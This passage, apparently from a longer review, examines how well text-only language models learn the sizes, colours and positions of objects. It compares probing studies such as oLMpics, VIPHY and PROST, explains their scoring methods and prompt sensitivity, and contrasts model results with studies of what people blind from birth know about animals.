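A given model may not pick up these clues. Shwartz and Choi tested models on questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. They added sentences of the kind that Gordon and Van Durme recommend, such as "But surprisingly she did not lose her appetite." Accuracy fell in four of the five models, from 59% to 56% in the first GPT. The models associated onions with watering eyes but largely ignored "not", so they treated it as plausible that a cook who had run out of onions was, surprisingly, not crying. These models date from 2018 and 2019, and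 larger ones may do better, but the newer models that Kondo and colleagues tested still missed the hints in verbs.

Text may in principle contain enough clues about position, even without spatial words. A program by Collell and colleagues predicted where two objects stand from sentences without spatial words as accurately as from sentences with prepositions, even for objects it had not seen before. But it had learned what the verbs imply about position from rectangles marking objects in photographs, while a text-only model has to work that out from other text.

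### What people blind from birth know about animals

People who have never seen an elephant also learn about its size largely from language. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of animals in Braille or print. The participants ordered 13 animals by size and 15 by height. Another 35 sighted people did the same online, and their orderings served as the standard.

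The average orders of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individual participants' orders were not. A sighted participant's size order agreed with the online standard 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a blind participant. For height, the figures were 62% and 30%. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, so the group result shows that the information reaches blind people, while the individual results show that most of them have an incomplete version of it.

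Blind participants knew the large differences in animal size but were unsure about the close ones. Both blind and sighted participants put elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently put bears above cows, or giraffes above elephants in height. Some of RoBERTa's errors in the size test by Talmor and colleagues look similar.

Blind and sighted participants differed most on colour. They also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour, and the two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to put into words. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is, rather than remember descriptions. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings,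 but not that it is black. Inferring appearance this way also leads to typical mistakes, such as saying that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, which half of the blind participants did.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, offered a simpler explanation, reporting bias. In 750 million words of film and television subtitles, the colour mentioned most often was wrong for 23 of the 30 animals ("white elephant"), and only a quarter of all colour mentions were typical. On this view, blind people may well learn from descriptions, but the descriptions are bad. Ostarek and colleagues also object that people have to learn somewhere that a crow is a bird, and probably learn it from language.

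Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, showed that a simple program can learn something about animals' appearance from text. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words while learning to predict their neighbours. The distances between animals' vectors partly matched human judgements of shape, texture and colour, though the match was much weaker for colour than for shape. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, replied that blind and sighted people agree with each other more than either group agrees with the program, which also assigned feathers to goldfish. Neither paper tested size. But an animal's kind is a better guide to its size and shape than to its colour, so text-only models should do better on size than on colour, at least for large differences.

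In a later experiment, reported in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind adults, sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 how many colours 60 man-made objects are likely to have. All three gave higher estimates for objects that benefit from having many colours, such as a fairy tale book, than for objects that don't, such as an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of sighted people at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between sighted people and 0.5 between GPT-4 and either group. Hauptman and colleagues describe this GPT-4 as trained only on text, which outsiders cannot verify. If they are right, text contains enough information about what objects are for to allow a decent guess at how they look.

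Comparing text-only models to blind people works less well for size than for colour. Blind people touch things, walk through houses and know the size of their own bodies, so when they read that an animal is as tall as a man, they can relate that height to something they have felt. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* found that blind people gestured less often than sighted people when asked to mime animals and objects too big to handle, but just as often for objects they can hold. A text-only model has no experience of handling objects. It can learn that a horse is taller than a dog and stands about 160 centimetres at the shoulder, but it can learn what a centimetre is only from how the word relates to other words.

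## Fill-in-the-blank tests of size, and why the same model scores 54% and 84%

RoBERTa-large scored 84% on Talmor and colleagues' size comparisons and 54% on Liu and colleagues'. In both tests it filled in a blank in a sentence, with no training on the task. But the two groups used different sentences and objects and chose the sentence in different ways, and any of these differences could have caused the gap.

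### From a blank to an answer

The researcher writes a template, a sentence with a blank and slots for two objects. The template in *oLMpics* is "The size of a X is usually much ____ than the size of a Y". A program fills the slots with two objects, such as a nail and a fork, and gives the sentence to a masked model. The model scores every entry in its vocabulary as a candidate for the blank, which is about 30,000 entries for BERT and about 50,000 for RoBERTa.

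The program discards all the scores except those of the allowed words, and converts these into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two allowed words, the formula is

P("larger") = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a is the score for "larger" and b is the score for "smaller". The more probable word counts as the model's answer.

This procedure always produces an answer, even when both words are improbable and nearly tied, as they were in the sofa and mountain item. A mistake that narrow counts as much as one where the model puts 99% probability on the wrong word. Each allowed word also has to be a single entry in the model's vocabulary, because the sentence has only one blank.

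Li and colleagues turned Liu's items into fill-in-the-blank questions, such as "is the ant larger than the bird? ____", and allowed "yes" or "no" as answers. Some models favour one of these words whatever the question, so the researchers adjusted each word's probability by an estimate of how likely the model is to give it in general.

### Scoring whole sentences

For next-word models, researchers compare two complete sentences, one with each word. Li and colleagues did this for the OPT models using a measure called perplexity. Let p₁ be the probability the model gives to the first token of a sentence, p₂ the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on up to pₙ. Then

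perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A perplexity of 35 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer.

One of Li and colleagues' examples compares a coin with a table. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each word is one token.

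| Part of the sentence | "A coin is smaller than a table" | "A coin is larger than a table" |
|---|---|---|
| "A coin is" | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| "smaller" or "larger" | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| "than a" | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "table" | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Whole sentence | 1.44 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.96 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Perplexity | 35.4 | 37.5 |

After "A coin is", this model gives "larger" twice the probability of "smaller". But it gives "table" three times the probability after "smaller than a" as after "larger than a", so the correct sentence is more probable overall. If "larger" had been four times as probable as "smaller", the wrong sentence would have been more probable, with no change in how the model relates coins to tables. Li and colleagues corrected the masked models' answers for a general preference between the two words, but they describe no such correction for OPT.

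In *Life after BERT* (2022), Lialin, Zhao and colleagues scored GPT-2 by the total probability of each sentence. This gives the same answer as perplexity whenever the two versions of a sentence have the same number of tokens.

### The scores side by side

Lialin and colleagues also reran the tests from *oLMpics* on 29 models, including four of the five that Talmor and colleagues had used. Liu and colleagues repeated their procedure on RelativeSize, the dataset of 41 objects whose relative sizes are obvious to people. This makes five results for the same two models, and guessing would score 50% in each.

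| Test | Sentence | Objects | How the researchers chose the sentence | RoBERTa-large | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmor and colleagues | "The size of a X is usually much ____ than the size of a Y" | 35 objects | Best average score across the models | 84% | 52% |
| Lialin and colleagues | The same, though their printed example lacks "much" | The same | Reused Talmor's | 87.4% | 52.4% |
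| Liu and colleagues, own dataset | "X is ____ than Y" and rewordings | 25 objects | Best score on a separate part of the data | 54.1% | 49.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, RelativeSize | The same | 41 objects | The same | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Li and colleagues | "is the X larger than the Y? ____" and rewordings | Liu's 25 objects | No choice, average over all the wordings | 50.5% | 49.3% |

Both models scored at chance on height in every study that tested them. Liu and colleagues report 50.8% for each, and Li and colleagues report 50.1% for RoBERTa-large and 49.1% for BERT-large.

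Li and colleagues also tested four sizes of OPT on the size items. The score rose from 46.0% with 125 million parameters to 51.1% with 1.3 billion, 57.6% with 13 billion and 59.2% with 175 billion, and they conclude that knowledge of size improves as models grow. On height, the largest OPT did no better than the smallest, scoring 55.8% against 56.8%.

The 59.2% is an average over different wordings, whose scores had a standard deviation of 9 points. Part of that spread may come from a mistake. Li and colleagues list ten wordings for OPT, and one of them, as printed, has the objects the wrong way round. For the fact that a coin is smaller than a table, it produces "compared with the coin, the table is smaller", so a model that knew every size perfectly would score 0% with it. If OPT-175B were right 61.5% of the time with the other nine wordings, and therefore 38.5% of the time with this one,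 its average would be the reported 59.2% and the standard deviation would be about 7 points. So if the researchers used the wording as printed, it could account for most of the spread, though it would have lowered the average by only about two points.

The newest of these models, OPT, dates from 2022, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current text-only model would do on the same items.

### Is BERT really at chance?

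BERT scored between 49% and 56% in all these tests. It did better when Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues had it rank candidate nouns, although their scores are not ordinary accuracies.

Li and colleagues report a less noticed exception in an appendix. They compared the activations that summarise whole phrases instead of having BERT fill a blank. A coin counted as smaller than a table if the summary of "a photo of a coin" was closer than that of "a photo of a table" to the summary of "a photo of a small object". They had designed this method for image-trained models, but with it BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 66.1% on Liu's size items and 65.5% on height, compared with 49.9% and 50.6% on the yes/no questions.

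Li and colleagues describe the new results as still close to random guessing, which seems too harsh for 66% on 500 items. But the scores had a standard deviation of nearly 8 points across wordings, and BERT-large scored only 53.8% on size. Li and colleagues may also have reported the score for the adjective that worked best, as they did for the image-trained models. Still, the result suggests that BERT-base has some information about size that the yes/no questions did not reveal.

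### Scores of 50% that do not come from guessing

A model that scores 50% is often giving the same answer every time rather than picking at random.

In the rerun by Lialin and colleagues, the more common answer was right for 50.6% of the size items, so a model that always gives the same answer scores either 50.6% or 49.4%. Seven of the 29 models have one of these two scores. Some may have scored this by coincidence, but most probably filled the blank with the same word whatever the objects were.

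In Li and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large also probably gave the same answer to both orders of most height pairs. Liu's dataset has every pair in both orders, so a model that always does this scores exactly 50%, whatever the wording. If a model guessed at random on 500 items, its scores for different wordings would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. RoBERTa-large's standard deviation on the height items was only 0.45 points, much too small for random guessing. On size it was 1.5 points, so the evidence there is weaker.

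A model like this isn't really comparing the objects. Its score can't show whether it knows nothing about them or whether its preference for one answer is so strong that what it knows never changes the result.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Chance can't explain the gap. Lialin and colleagues got 87.4% for RoBERTa-large, close to the original 84%.

The objects might explain the gap if Liu's 25 were unusually hard or badly chosen. Liu and colleagues partly tested this by running their procedure on a second list of objects, RelativeSize, where RoBERTa-large scored 48.9%. The model therefore fails with their sentences on both lists. But nobody tried Talmor's sentence on either list, so the model's success with that sentence may still depend partly on Talmor's objects.

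Close comparisons are harder, but Liu's dataset doesn't have enough of them to explain RoBERTa-large's score of 54%. In 150 of the 250 pairs, the objects are at least two size groups apart, such as an ant and a sofa. A model that got all of these right and guessed on the other 100 would score 80%. RoBERTa-large must therefore have got many of the easy pairs wrong too. Liu and colleagues report that it often judged an ant to be larger than the other object.

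Talmor and colleagues chose the sentence that gave the best results, but that choice alone can't produce a score like 84%. If someone tried ten useless sentences on 500 items, the best would score about 53% by luck.

The wording of the sentences is a more plausible explanation. Talmor's sentence mentions size explicitly, and "usually much" shows that the claim is general and the difference is big, so hardly anything fits the blank except a word like "larger" or "smaller". In Liu and colleagues' "A sofa is ____ than a mountain", the missing word could just as well be "softer" or "cheaper". They did try other wordings by translating their sentence into German and back, keeping up to ten candidates for the sentence and for the answer words. But this method tends to return close paraphrases, so they probably never tried anything like Talmor's sentence.

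There is a similar explanation for Li and colleagues' yes/no questions. Several have no articles or capital letters, such as "is ant larger than bird? ____!", and such sentences are rare in the books and Wikipedia text BERT learned from. Li and colleagues say that questions worked better than filling in the comparative, but they give no figures, and the alternative they mention, "Is a coin ____ than table", isn't grammatical.

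So the wording is probably the main cause of the gap, though the only evidence for this is that the other explanations seem too weak. A direct test would put Liu's objects into Talmor's sentence and Talmor's objects into Liu's. None of these papers did that, though RoBERTa-large is small enough to run on a laptop. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues cite *oLMpics*, so they may not have known about the conflict.

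### The controls in oLMpics

Talmor and colleagues also checked whether RoBERTa-large's success came from what it had learned from text. They fine-tuned each model on comparisons of animals and tested it on other objects, such as laptops and houses, so it couldn't do well by remembering objects from the training examples.

As in their experiment on ages, they ran a control with the language removed, leaving only the two objects and the blank ("cat ____ mouse"). A second control replaced important words in the sentence with nonsense such as "blah". If a model learns just as fast from these versions as from the normal sentence, its understanding of the sentence isn't helping it learn the task. They also trained a baseline that had only simple word vectors.

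| Model | Before training | Best score after training | Average loss with the language removed | Average loss with nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 84% | 91% | 26 points | 22 points |
| BERT-large, whole words hidden in training | 55% | 81% | 9 points | 9 points |
| BERT-large | 52% | 66% | 4 points | 5 points |
| BERT-base | 56% | 72% | 3 points | 2 points |
| RoBERTa-base | 50% | 74% | 0 points | 8 points |
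| Baseline with word vectors | 46% | 74% | 1 point | 2 points |

The drops in accuracy are averages over all of training, weighted toward the early part. RoBERTa-large averaged 88% with the normal sentence, so it averaged about 62% with the language removed, not much above the baseline's 57%. Its success therefore depends on the language in the sentence.

The other four models improved with training, but three of them did no better than the baseline, so their gains probably came from the training examples. The baseline, trained on animals, scored 74% on objects such as laptops and houses, so even simple word vectors must contain some information about size.

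When Lialin and colleagues fine-tuned the models, BERT-large rose from 52.4% to 90.4%, while RoBERTa-large stayed at 87%. But they compare these scores only with the score for always giving the most common answer. Without a baseline like Talmor's, we can't tell how much of BERT-large's improvement came from knowledge it already had.

None of these controls rules out a model that uses only one of the objects. As with Liu's size items, such a model could score up to about 80% if the objects are spread evenly over the size scale, not far below RoBERTa-large's 84%. Talmor and colleagues noticed that RoBERTa-large mostly answered "larger" when the second object was the sun, as if it were ignoring the rest of the sentence. The score is good evidence that the model knows which things are big, but weaker evidence that it compares them. A control that hid one of the objects would have helped to test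 this.

### Why success is better evidence than failure

The template is the same for every pair, so it can't indicate which object is larger. If a model does much better than chance on a balanced test, the information must come from what it has learned about the objects. This is why Talmor and colleagues trust successes more than failures. A model can fail for many reasons besides not knowing the sizes, such as an odd sentence, a strong preference for one answer, or even punctuation. Lialin and colleagues found that adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changed the score by more than 10 points in 6% of cases across all their models and the *oLMpics* tasks.

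Choosing the best wording can make a score too high or too low. It makes the score too high if researchers choose the wording on a few items and report the result on the same items. For example, the best of ten useless wordings will score about 67% on 20 items by luck. Liu and colleagues prevented this by choosing the wording on a separate part of the data. But the five parts of their data share no objects. Taken literally, that leaves about five objects in each part, which can form at most 20 ordered pairs. With so few items, they may have picked a poor wording over a better one, which would make their scores too low.

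The score can also be too low because the best wording for one model may be bad for another. Talmor and colleagues chose the sentence with the best average, which may not be the best one for BERT. Lialin and colleagues found that wording affected models very differently when they tried four new wordings of a task about opposites on four versions of GPT-2. With one wording, the smallest version scored 59.6% and the largest 48.4%. With another, the smallest scored 51.6% and the largest 61.4%.

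Even training the prompt doesn't always help. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues used training examples to tune the prompt's numerical representation automatically instead of picking words by hand. On their size test, BERT's score fell from 80.0% to 69.9% with "larger" and from 67.1% to 55.7% with "smaller".

Averaging over all the wordings, as Li and colleagues did, instead measures how well a model does with a typical wording. Bad wordings lower the average, so a model can have learned a lot about size and still score poorly. Their averages and Talmor's 84% could therefore both accurately describe RoBERTa-large's performance.

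### Other models on the oLMpics test

Only four of the 29 models that Lialin and colleagues tested on size did much better than chance. Two were T5-xl (90.0%) and T5-large (79.8%), from a family of Google models that learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The others were RoBERTa-large (87.4%) and the largest ALBERT v2 model (78.8%). Of the remaining 25 models, two scored 61% and 23 scored between 48% and 59%.

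Some models failed even though they were trained on the same text as models that succeeded. Facebook's BART-large was trained on the same 160 gigabytes of text as RoBERTa-large, but it scored 50.8% while RoBERTa-large scored 87%. The text therefore contained enough information about size to do well, and BART-large either didn't learn it or couldn't show it in this test.

Model size doesn't explain the differences either. The GPT-2 models scored between 50.3% and 52.6%, even though the largest has about four times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. Sentence scoring may partly explain their low scores, since a model's strong preference for "larger" or "smaller" could decide every answer, but Lialin and colleagues didn't test this.

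The T5 models improved steadily with size, from 48.2% for the smallest to 90.0% for the largest. But the largest model of the revised version, T5 v1.1, scored 49.4%. Google mixed labelled tasks, such as question answering, into the training of the original T5 and left them out of v1.1. This may be why the original did so well, and if so, its 90% doesn't come from predicting text alone. The versions also differ in design, which could also explain the gap.

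### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

Newer models are also sensitive to wording, though researchers disagree about how much. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, two prompts with the same meaning but different formats gave scores up to 76 points apart. In another, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, rewording the prompt could change which model scored highest. Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 45 points higher with its best.

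In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems from three tests of mathematics and general knowledge, producing about 20 versions of each problem. A second language model checked that the right answer had stayed the same. The researchers gave the problems to eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On average, the share of problems a model solved in at least one version was 74.7 points higher than the share it solved in every version.

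That number makes the problem look worse than it is. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will get at least one of 20 versions right more than 99% of the time. A model that is right 95% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get all 20 versions right for only about 36% of the problems. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, scored 94.8% on the original school mathematics problems and solved 38.0% of them in every version, so its accuracy with a typical rewording may have been almost as high as with the original. The experiment does show that wording affects which problems a model solves.

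In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of models' sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for each of six tests. When they scored the multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, results varied widely. On one science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote its answer freely and another model judged the answer, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

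Fill-in-the-blank and sentence-scoring tests of size both rely on the probabilities a model gives to the permitted answers, so the low scores of BERT and RoBERTa may partly reflect the method. Researchers can't check this by letting these models answer freely, because they only fill in blanks, but they could let a newer text-only model do so.

Hua and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Thakur and colleagues, who also used a model as the judge. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and answer format but kept the questions the same, while Thakur and colleagues reworded the questions. Newer models may handle different instructions well but still make mistakes when a question is reworded. Even in Hua and colleagues' experiment, human judges found that only 73% of the questions they checked were answered correctly in all 12 versions or incorrectly in all 12.

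*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these newer studies to the size tests. It tested how ten models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters compare the heights of buildings, the lengths of rivers and eight other quantities. People write down the heights of famous buildings, so models can learn them from text more easily than the size of a cup. The researchers asked about each pair in six wordings and both orders, for a total of 12 versions.

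The order in which the question named the two things affected the models' answers more than any other superficial cue. The smallest Qwen model was about twice as likely to be right when the larger thing came in the position it favoured. The models also did better when asked for the larger thing than for the smaller one, but this difference shrank as the models grew and was negligible for the largest Qwen model. When only the wording changed, the models usually gave the same answer.

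Lehmann and colleagues also asked the models for numbers, such as the height of each building in metres. Comparing those numbers gave the right order considerably more often than asking the models to compare the two things directly. The smallest models barely beat guessing on the direct comparisons, although their own numbers would have given better answers. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering raised their accuracy on the direct comparisons by 5 to 9 points.

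## Tests of relative position

Position is more complicated than size. A man can be inside a car, beside it or, if he is repairing it, below it. To place him correctly, a model has to combine information about the person, the object and the action.

Knowing where things typically are is also different from inferring positions from what a text states. "A man drives the car" doesn't mention where the man is, so the reader has to know that drivers sit inside cars. But a reader who knows nothing about crockery can work out from "The cup is left of the plate, and the plate is left of the jug" that the cup is left of the jug.

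Most recent tests give the positions in the prompt, and text-only models do poorly on many of them. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Dialectical language model evaluation*, told GPT-3.5 that point b was left of point c and point d was right of c. When they asked whether b was left or right of d, the model answered that this was impossible to determine. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, an open text-only model, scored 42.6% on questions about scenes described in words, and that letting models reason before answering helped more than anything else. People easily score 100% on the written puzzles about turning viewpoints in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), while language models do badly. Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre (2024), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models*, got better results by writing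 each object's coordinates into the text and training the models to use them. Because these tests supply the positions, their scores don't show whether a model already knows where things usually are, such as where a driver sits.

### A man driving a car and a man washing it

Liu and colleagues test typical position with items that pair each object with two actions, such as driving and washing a car. They also made a version with unusual people and objects. Both versions offer four prepositions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

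| Model | Accuracy | Spread | F1 | Accuracy, unusual version | Spread, unusual version | F1, unusual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 26.1% | 4.2 | 19.0 | 27.4% | 3.2 | 19.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.0% | 15.4 | 20.1 | 29.5% | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The spread is the standard deviation over five runs, each with its own wording and about 180 test items. Random guessing on 180 items gives a spread of about 3 points, so BERT-large's 4.2 is close to chance. RoBERTa-large's 15.4 is about five times the spread from guessing, so some of its runs must have scored far above 31% and others far below.

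The most likely explanation is that RoBERTa-large favours one preposition under one wording and a different one under another. Its score would then depend on how often the favoured preposition is right, which ranges from almost never to half the time. The F1 scores fit this explanation. F1 here is the average of separate scores for the four prepositions, so a model can't do well by being right only about "beside". Both models have a lower F1 than accuracy, as they would if they gave one or two of the answers most of the time.

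Liu and colleagues don't report the score for always choosing the most common preposition. If that preposition were right in a third of the items, this strategy would beat both models.

RoBERTa-large gave the same answer for both actions in 64% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. For example, it put the man in the same place whether he was driving the car or washing it. The two right answers always differ, so a repeated answer is wrong for at least one of the actions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model favours certain positions for a given person and object, regardless of the action. Training on text could easily produce this tendency, since a model that has learned which preposition usually goes with "car" will fill many blanks correctly without using the verb.

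RoBERTa-large doesn't seem to know the usual position for each object either. If its repeated answer had always suited one of the two actions, those cases alone would have given it 32%, but it scored only 31% in total. So it must sometimes have repeated a position that suited neither action. It may also have favoured one position, such as "beside", for most objects. Researchers could test this by keeping the verb the same, changing the noun and counting how often the answer changes.

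The 64% figure can also hide small effects of the verb. Suppose the model gives "inside" a probability of 60% when the man drives the car and 45% when he washes it, with the other three words splitting the rest equally. The verb has moved the probability in the right direction, but "inside" is still the most likely word both times.

Liu and colleagues also turned the items into 448 yes/no questions, such as "A man washes the car. Is the man inside the car?" UnifiedQA, a text-only model that the Allen Institute for AI trained further on question answering, got 56.7% right. Guessing would score 50%, so the model probably did slightly better than chance.

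### Enchantresses and foals

A model might do well on a scene like a boy riding a bicycle only because its training data contained many such scenes. To make the scenes less familiar, Liu and colleagues replaced the people and objects with more specific kinds from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. For example, a woman became an enchantress, and one item has a housefather feeding a foal. They removed any scene that appears in BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and had people check that the rest made sense.

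BERT-large and RoBERTa-large scored almost the same as before, which is what we would expect from models that know nothing about position. Picking prepositions at random would also give about the same score on both versions, as would always answering "beside". Liu and colleagues take the unchanged scores as a sign that the models are robust in uncommon situations, but a model can only show robustness if it was doing well to begin with. Their argument is more convincing for the image-trained model in the same experiment, which scored 56% and then 58%.

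Comparing the answers item by item would be more informative. If RoBERTa-large usually gave the same answer for the foal as for the horse, the unfamiliar words would not have affected whatever it was relying on, though that could still be a faulty shortcut. The filter is also incomplete, because BERT was trained on Wikipedia as well as books, and RoBERTa was trained on a large amount of web text.

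### Predicting where the horse is

Collell and colleagues avoided prepositions in the answers as well as the questions. Their program gets three words, such as "woman", "riding" and "horse", and the rectangle that marks the woman in a photograph. It predicts the rectangle that marks the horse, without seeing the photograph.

The researchers compared three ways of representing words for the program: GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, random numbers, and labels that only tell the words apart. The table shows how often the program was right about whether the second object was above or below the first.

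| Test data | GloVe vectors | Random numbers | Labels | Random predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phrases without prepositions | 75.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 52.2% |
| Combinations of words missing from the training data | 78.4% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 51.6% |
| Objects missing from the training data | 74.2% | 63.0% | 59.6% | 51.9% |

When all the words had appeared in training, the text-based vectors made hardly any difference. The program had learned from the photographs that people sit above the horses they ride, and it could apply this to new combinations of familiar words. For objects whose names had not appeared in training, the text-based vectors added 11 to 15 points. GloVe gives "boots" and "sandals" similar vectors because people use the words in similar ways, so a program that had learned where people wear sandals could place boots correctly without having been trained on the word.

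Text therefore helped with new objects, but only because the program had already learned from photographs where sandals go.

Collell and colleagues also trained a simpler version of the program to see how strongly each word moves the predicted rectangle up or down. Ignoring the sign, "flying" had a weight of 0.19 and "riding" 0.12, compared with 0.21 for "below" and 0.20 for "above". "Finding" and "pulled" had weights close to zero. Some verbs are therefore nearly as informative about height as prepositions, while others give little information without the nouns. Similarly, *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025) reports that a later program, SR-BERT, is not significantly worse at arranging objects from words like "wearing" and "holding" than from "above" and "left of".

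These programs do less well with odd scenes. Nuyts, Cartuyvels and Moens (2024), in *Explicitly Representing Syntax Improves Sentence-to-layout Prediction of Unexpected Situations*, tested several on sentences describing combinations that were probably absent from their training data. Scores dropped substantially, and the researchers conclude that the programs rely on correlations in that data. Collell's program had coped with combinations missing from its training data, but these were ordinary ones, such as a person holding a racket, taken from the 1,000 most frequent in the full dataset.

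### Above and below in a kitchen

*VIPHY* (Singh, Qasemi and Chen, 2022) also took its answers from photographs but turned them into words. Its position items test knowledge of which objects are typically above, below or level with each other in a bedroom, bathroom, kitchen, living room or office. The roughly 6,500 items cover 300 objects.

Distant objects can appear higher or lower in a photograph than they really are. A program therefore divided each photograph into three overlapping bands by distance from the camera and compared the heights of objects within each band. It then used objects that fell in two bands to link those bands. An item could have several right answers if different photographs gave different results, and the average was 1.28 per item.

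In the zero-shot test, the models filled the blank in sentences like "in a kitchen, the X is located ____ the Y". BERT-large scored 21.0% and RoBERTa-large 17.5%. The test covered only "above" and "below", so random guessing between them should score about 50%. The scores were probably low because the models could fill the blank with any word, and an answer like "near" counted as wrong. The same test on colours supports this explanation. RoBERTa-large scored 0.6%, whereas picking one of the 11 colours at random would have scored over 20%, because most objects had more than one right colour. UnifiedQA-large, which was given the options in the question, scored 63.0% on position. The low position scores are therefore weak evidence about what BERT and RoBERTa know.

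Singh and colleagues then kept the models fixed and trained a linear classifier on their output, using 20% of the items. This time "similar level" was also a possible answer, and guessing would score about 43%.

| Model | Accuracy after training the classifier |
|---|---|
| CapBERT | 69.9% |
| BERT-base | 67.3% |
| DeBERTa-xxl | 62.3% |
| UnifiedQA-large | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.9% |
| People | 95.1% |

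CapBERT is a BERT model that the researchers trained only on picture captions, without the pictures. It did better than all four image-trained models in the experiment, which scored between 63% and 66%. Singh and colleagues suggest that captions help because their prepositions mostly describe physical positions ("on the table"), while prepositions in other text are often abstract ("on schedule").

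The classifier may have learned some of this from its own training items. With about 1,300 training items on 300 objects, the average object appears in about nine, enough for the classifier to learn that lamps are usually high up and rugs are low. Talmor and colleagues addressed this problem in their size test by comparing the models with simple word vectors, but Singh and colleagues report no such baseline. The gap between the models and people is more reliable, though the human score comes from two of the researchers answering 100 items.

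*Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (2022) covers 11,700 relations between the parts of 100 everyday things, such as the yolk and shell of an egg. The language models of the time often got these relations wrong and contradicted simple constraints. Adding a program that adjusted the answers to make them consistent with one another improved accuracy by up to 20%, so the answers together evidently held more information than any single answer did.

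### Compass points and falling balls

*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) contains 18,736 multiple-choice questions about the physical world, each with four options. Only 16 concern direction. Twelve are about the compass, such as "A person is walking north. They turn left. They are now walking ____." The other four are about which way a ball is moving, for example just after someone drops it, with the options ground, sky, left and right.

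The models did better on direction than on any of the other nine concepts, averaging about 46% where guessing would score 25%. But the average depends heavily on how the researchers combined the questions. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say they count the four ball questions as a single template, but their published scores fit only if each ball question had as much weight as all 12 compass questions together. BERT-large's 70.0%, for example, is (3 + 6/12) ÷ 5, from three correct ball questions and six correct compass questions. The other scores break down the same way.

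| Model | Published score | Ball questions right (of 4) | Compass questions right (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA-large | 83.3% | 4 | 2 |
| BERT-large | 70.0% | 3 | 6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 66.7% | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 46.7% | 2 | 4 |
| Always "ground" and "north" | 45.0% | 2 | 3 |

A program that always answered "ground" and "north" would come close to the models' average. Even BERT-large's six correct compass answers are weak evidence, since a random guesser would get six or more right about one time in 18, and the researchers tested 17 models besides UnifiedQA. The direction scores therefore show very little about what the models know of compass directions or gravity.

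Some of the other questions compare sizes indirectly. In one, four balls fall from the heights of, for example, a table, a car, a house and a mountain, and the model has to pick the one that takes longest to land. The models averaged 28.6% on height and 25.2% on circumference, where guessing would again score 25%. But accuracy depended heavily on the order in which a question listed the objects. Averaged over all the questions about objects, it was 40% when the right object came last and 9% when it came third. Swapping "most" for "least", or "longest" for "shortest", changed accuracy by almost 18 points on average. The low scores may therefore partly reflect trouble with the question format.

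Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that models need experience of the physical world and that more text would bring only marginal gains. They point out that the largest T5 they tested scored only about six points higher than the smallest, despite having 48 times as many parameters. But the largest has only about 3 billion parameters, and the large gains on colour came from models with more than ten billion.

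### The same sentence after two contexts

A model's bias toward a particular word can distort all these tests. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) uses items designed to cancel this effect, each with two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, the first context is "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left." and the second replaces "left" with "right". The targets are "The piano is right of Ali." and "The piano is left of Ali."

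The model gets half a point if it assigns "The piano is right of Ali" a higher probability after Ali turns left than after Ali turns right. It gets the other half if the reverse holds for "The piano is left of Ali". A preference for the word "left" raises the probability of the second sentence after both turns, so it has little effect on the comparison. A model that ignores the context scores 50%.

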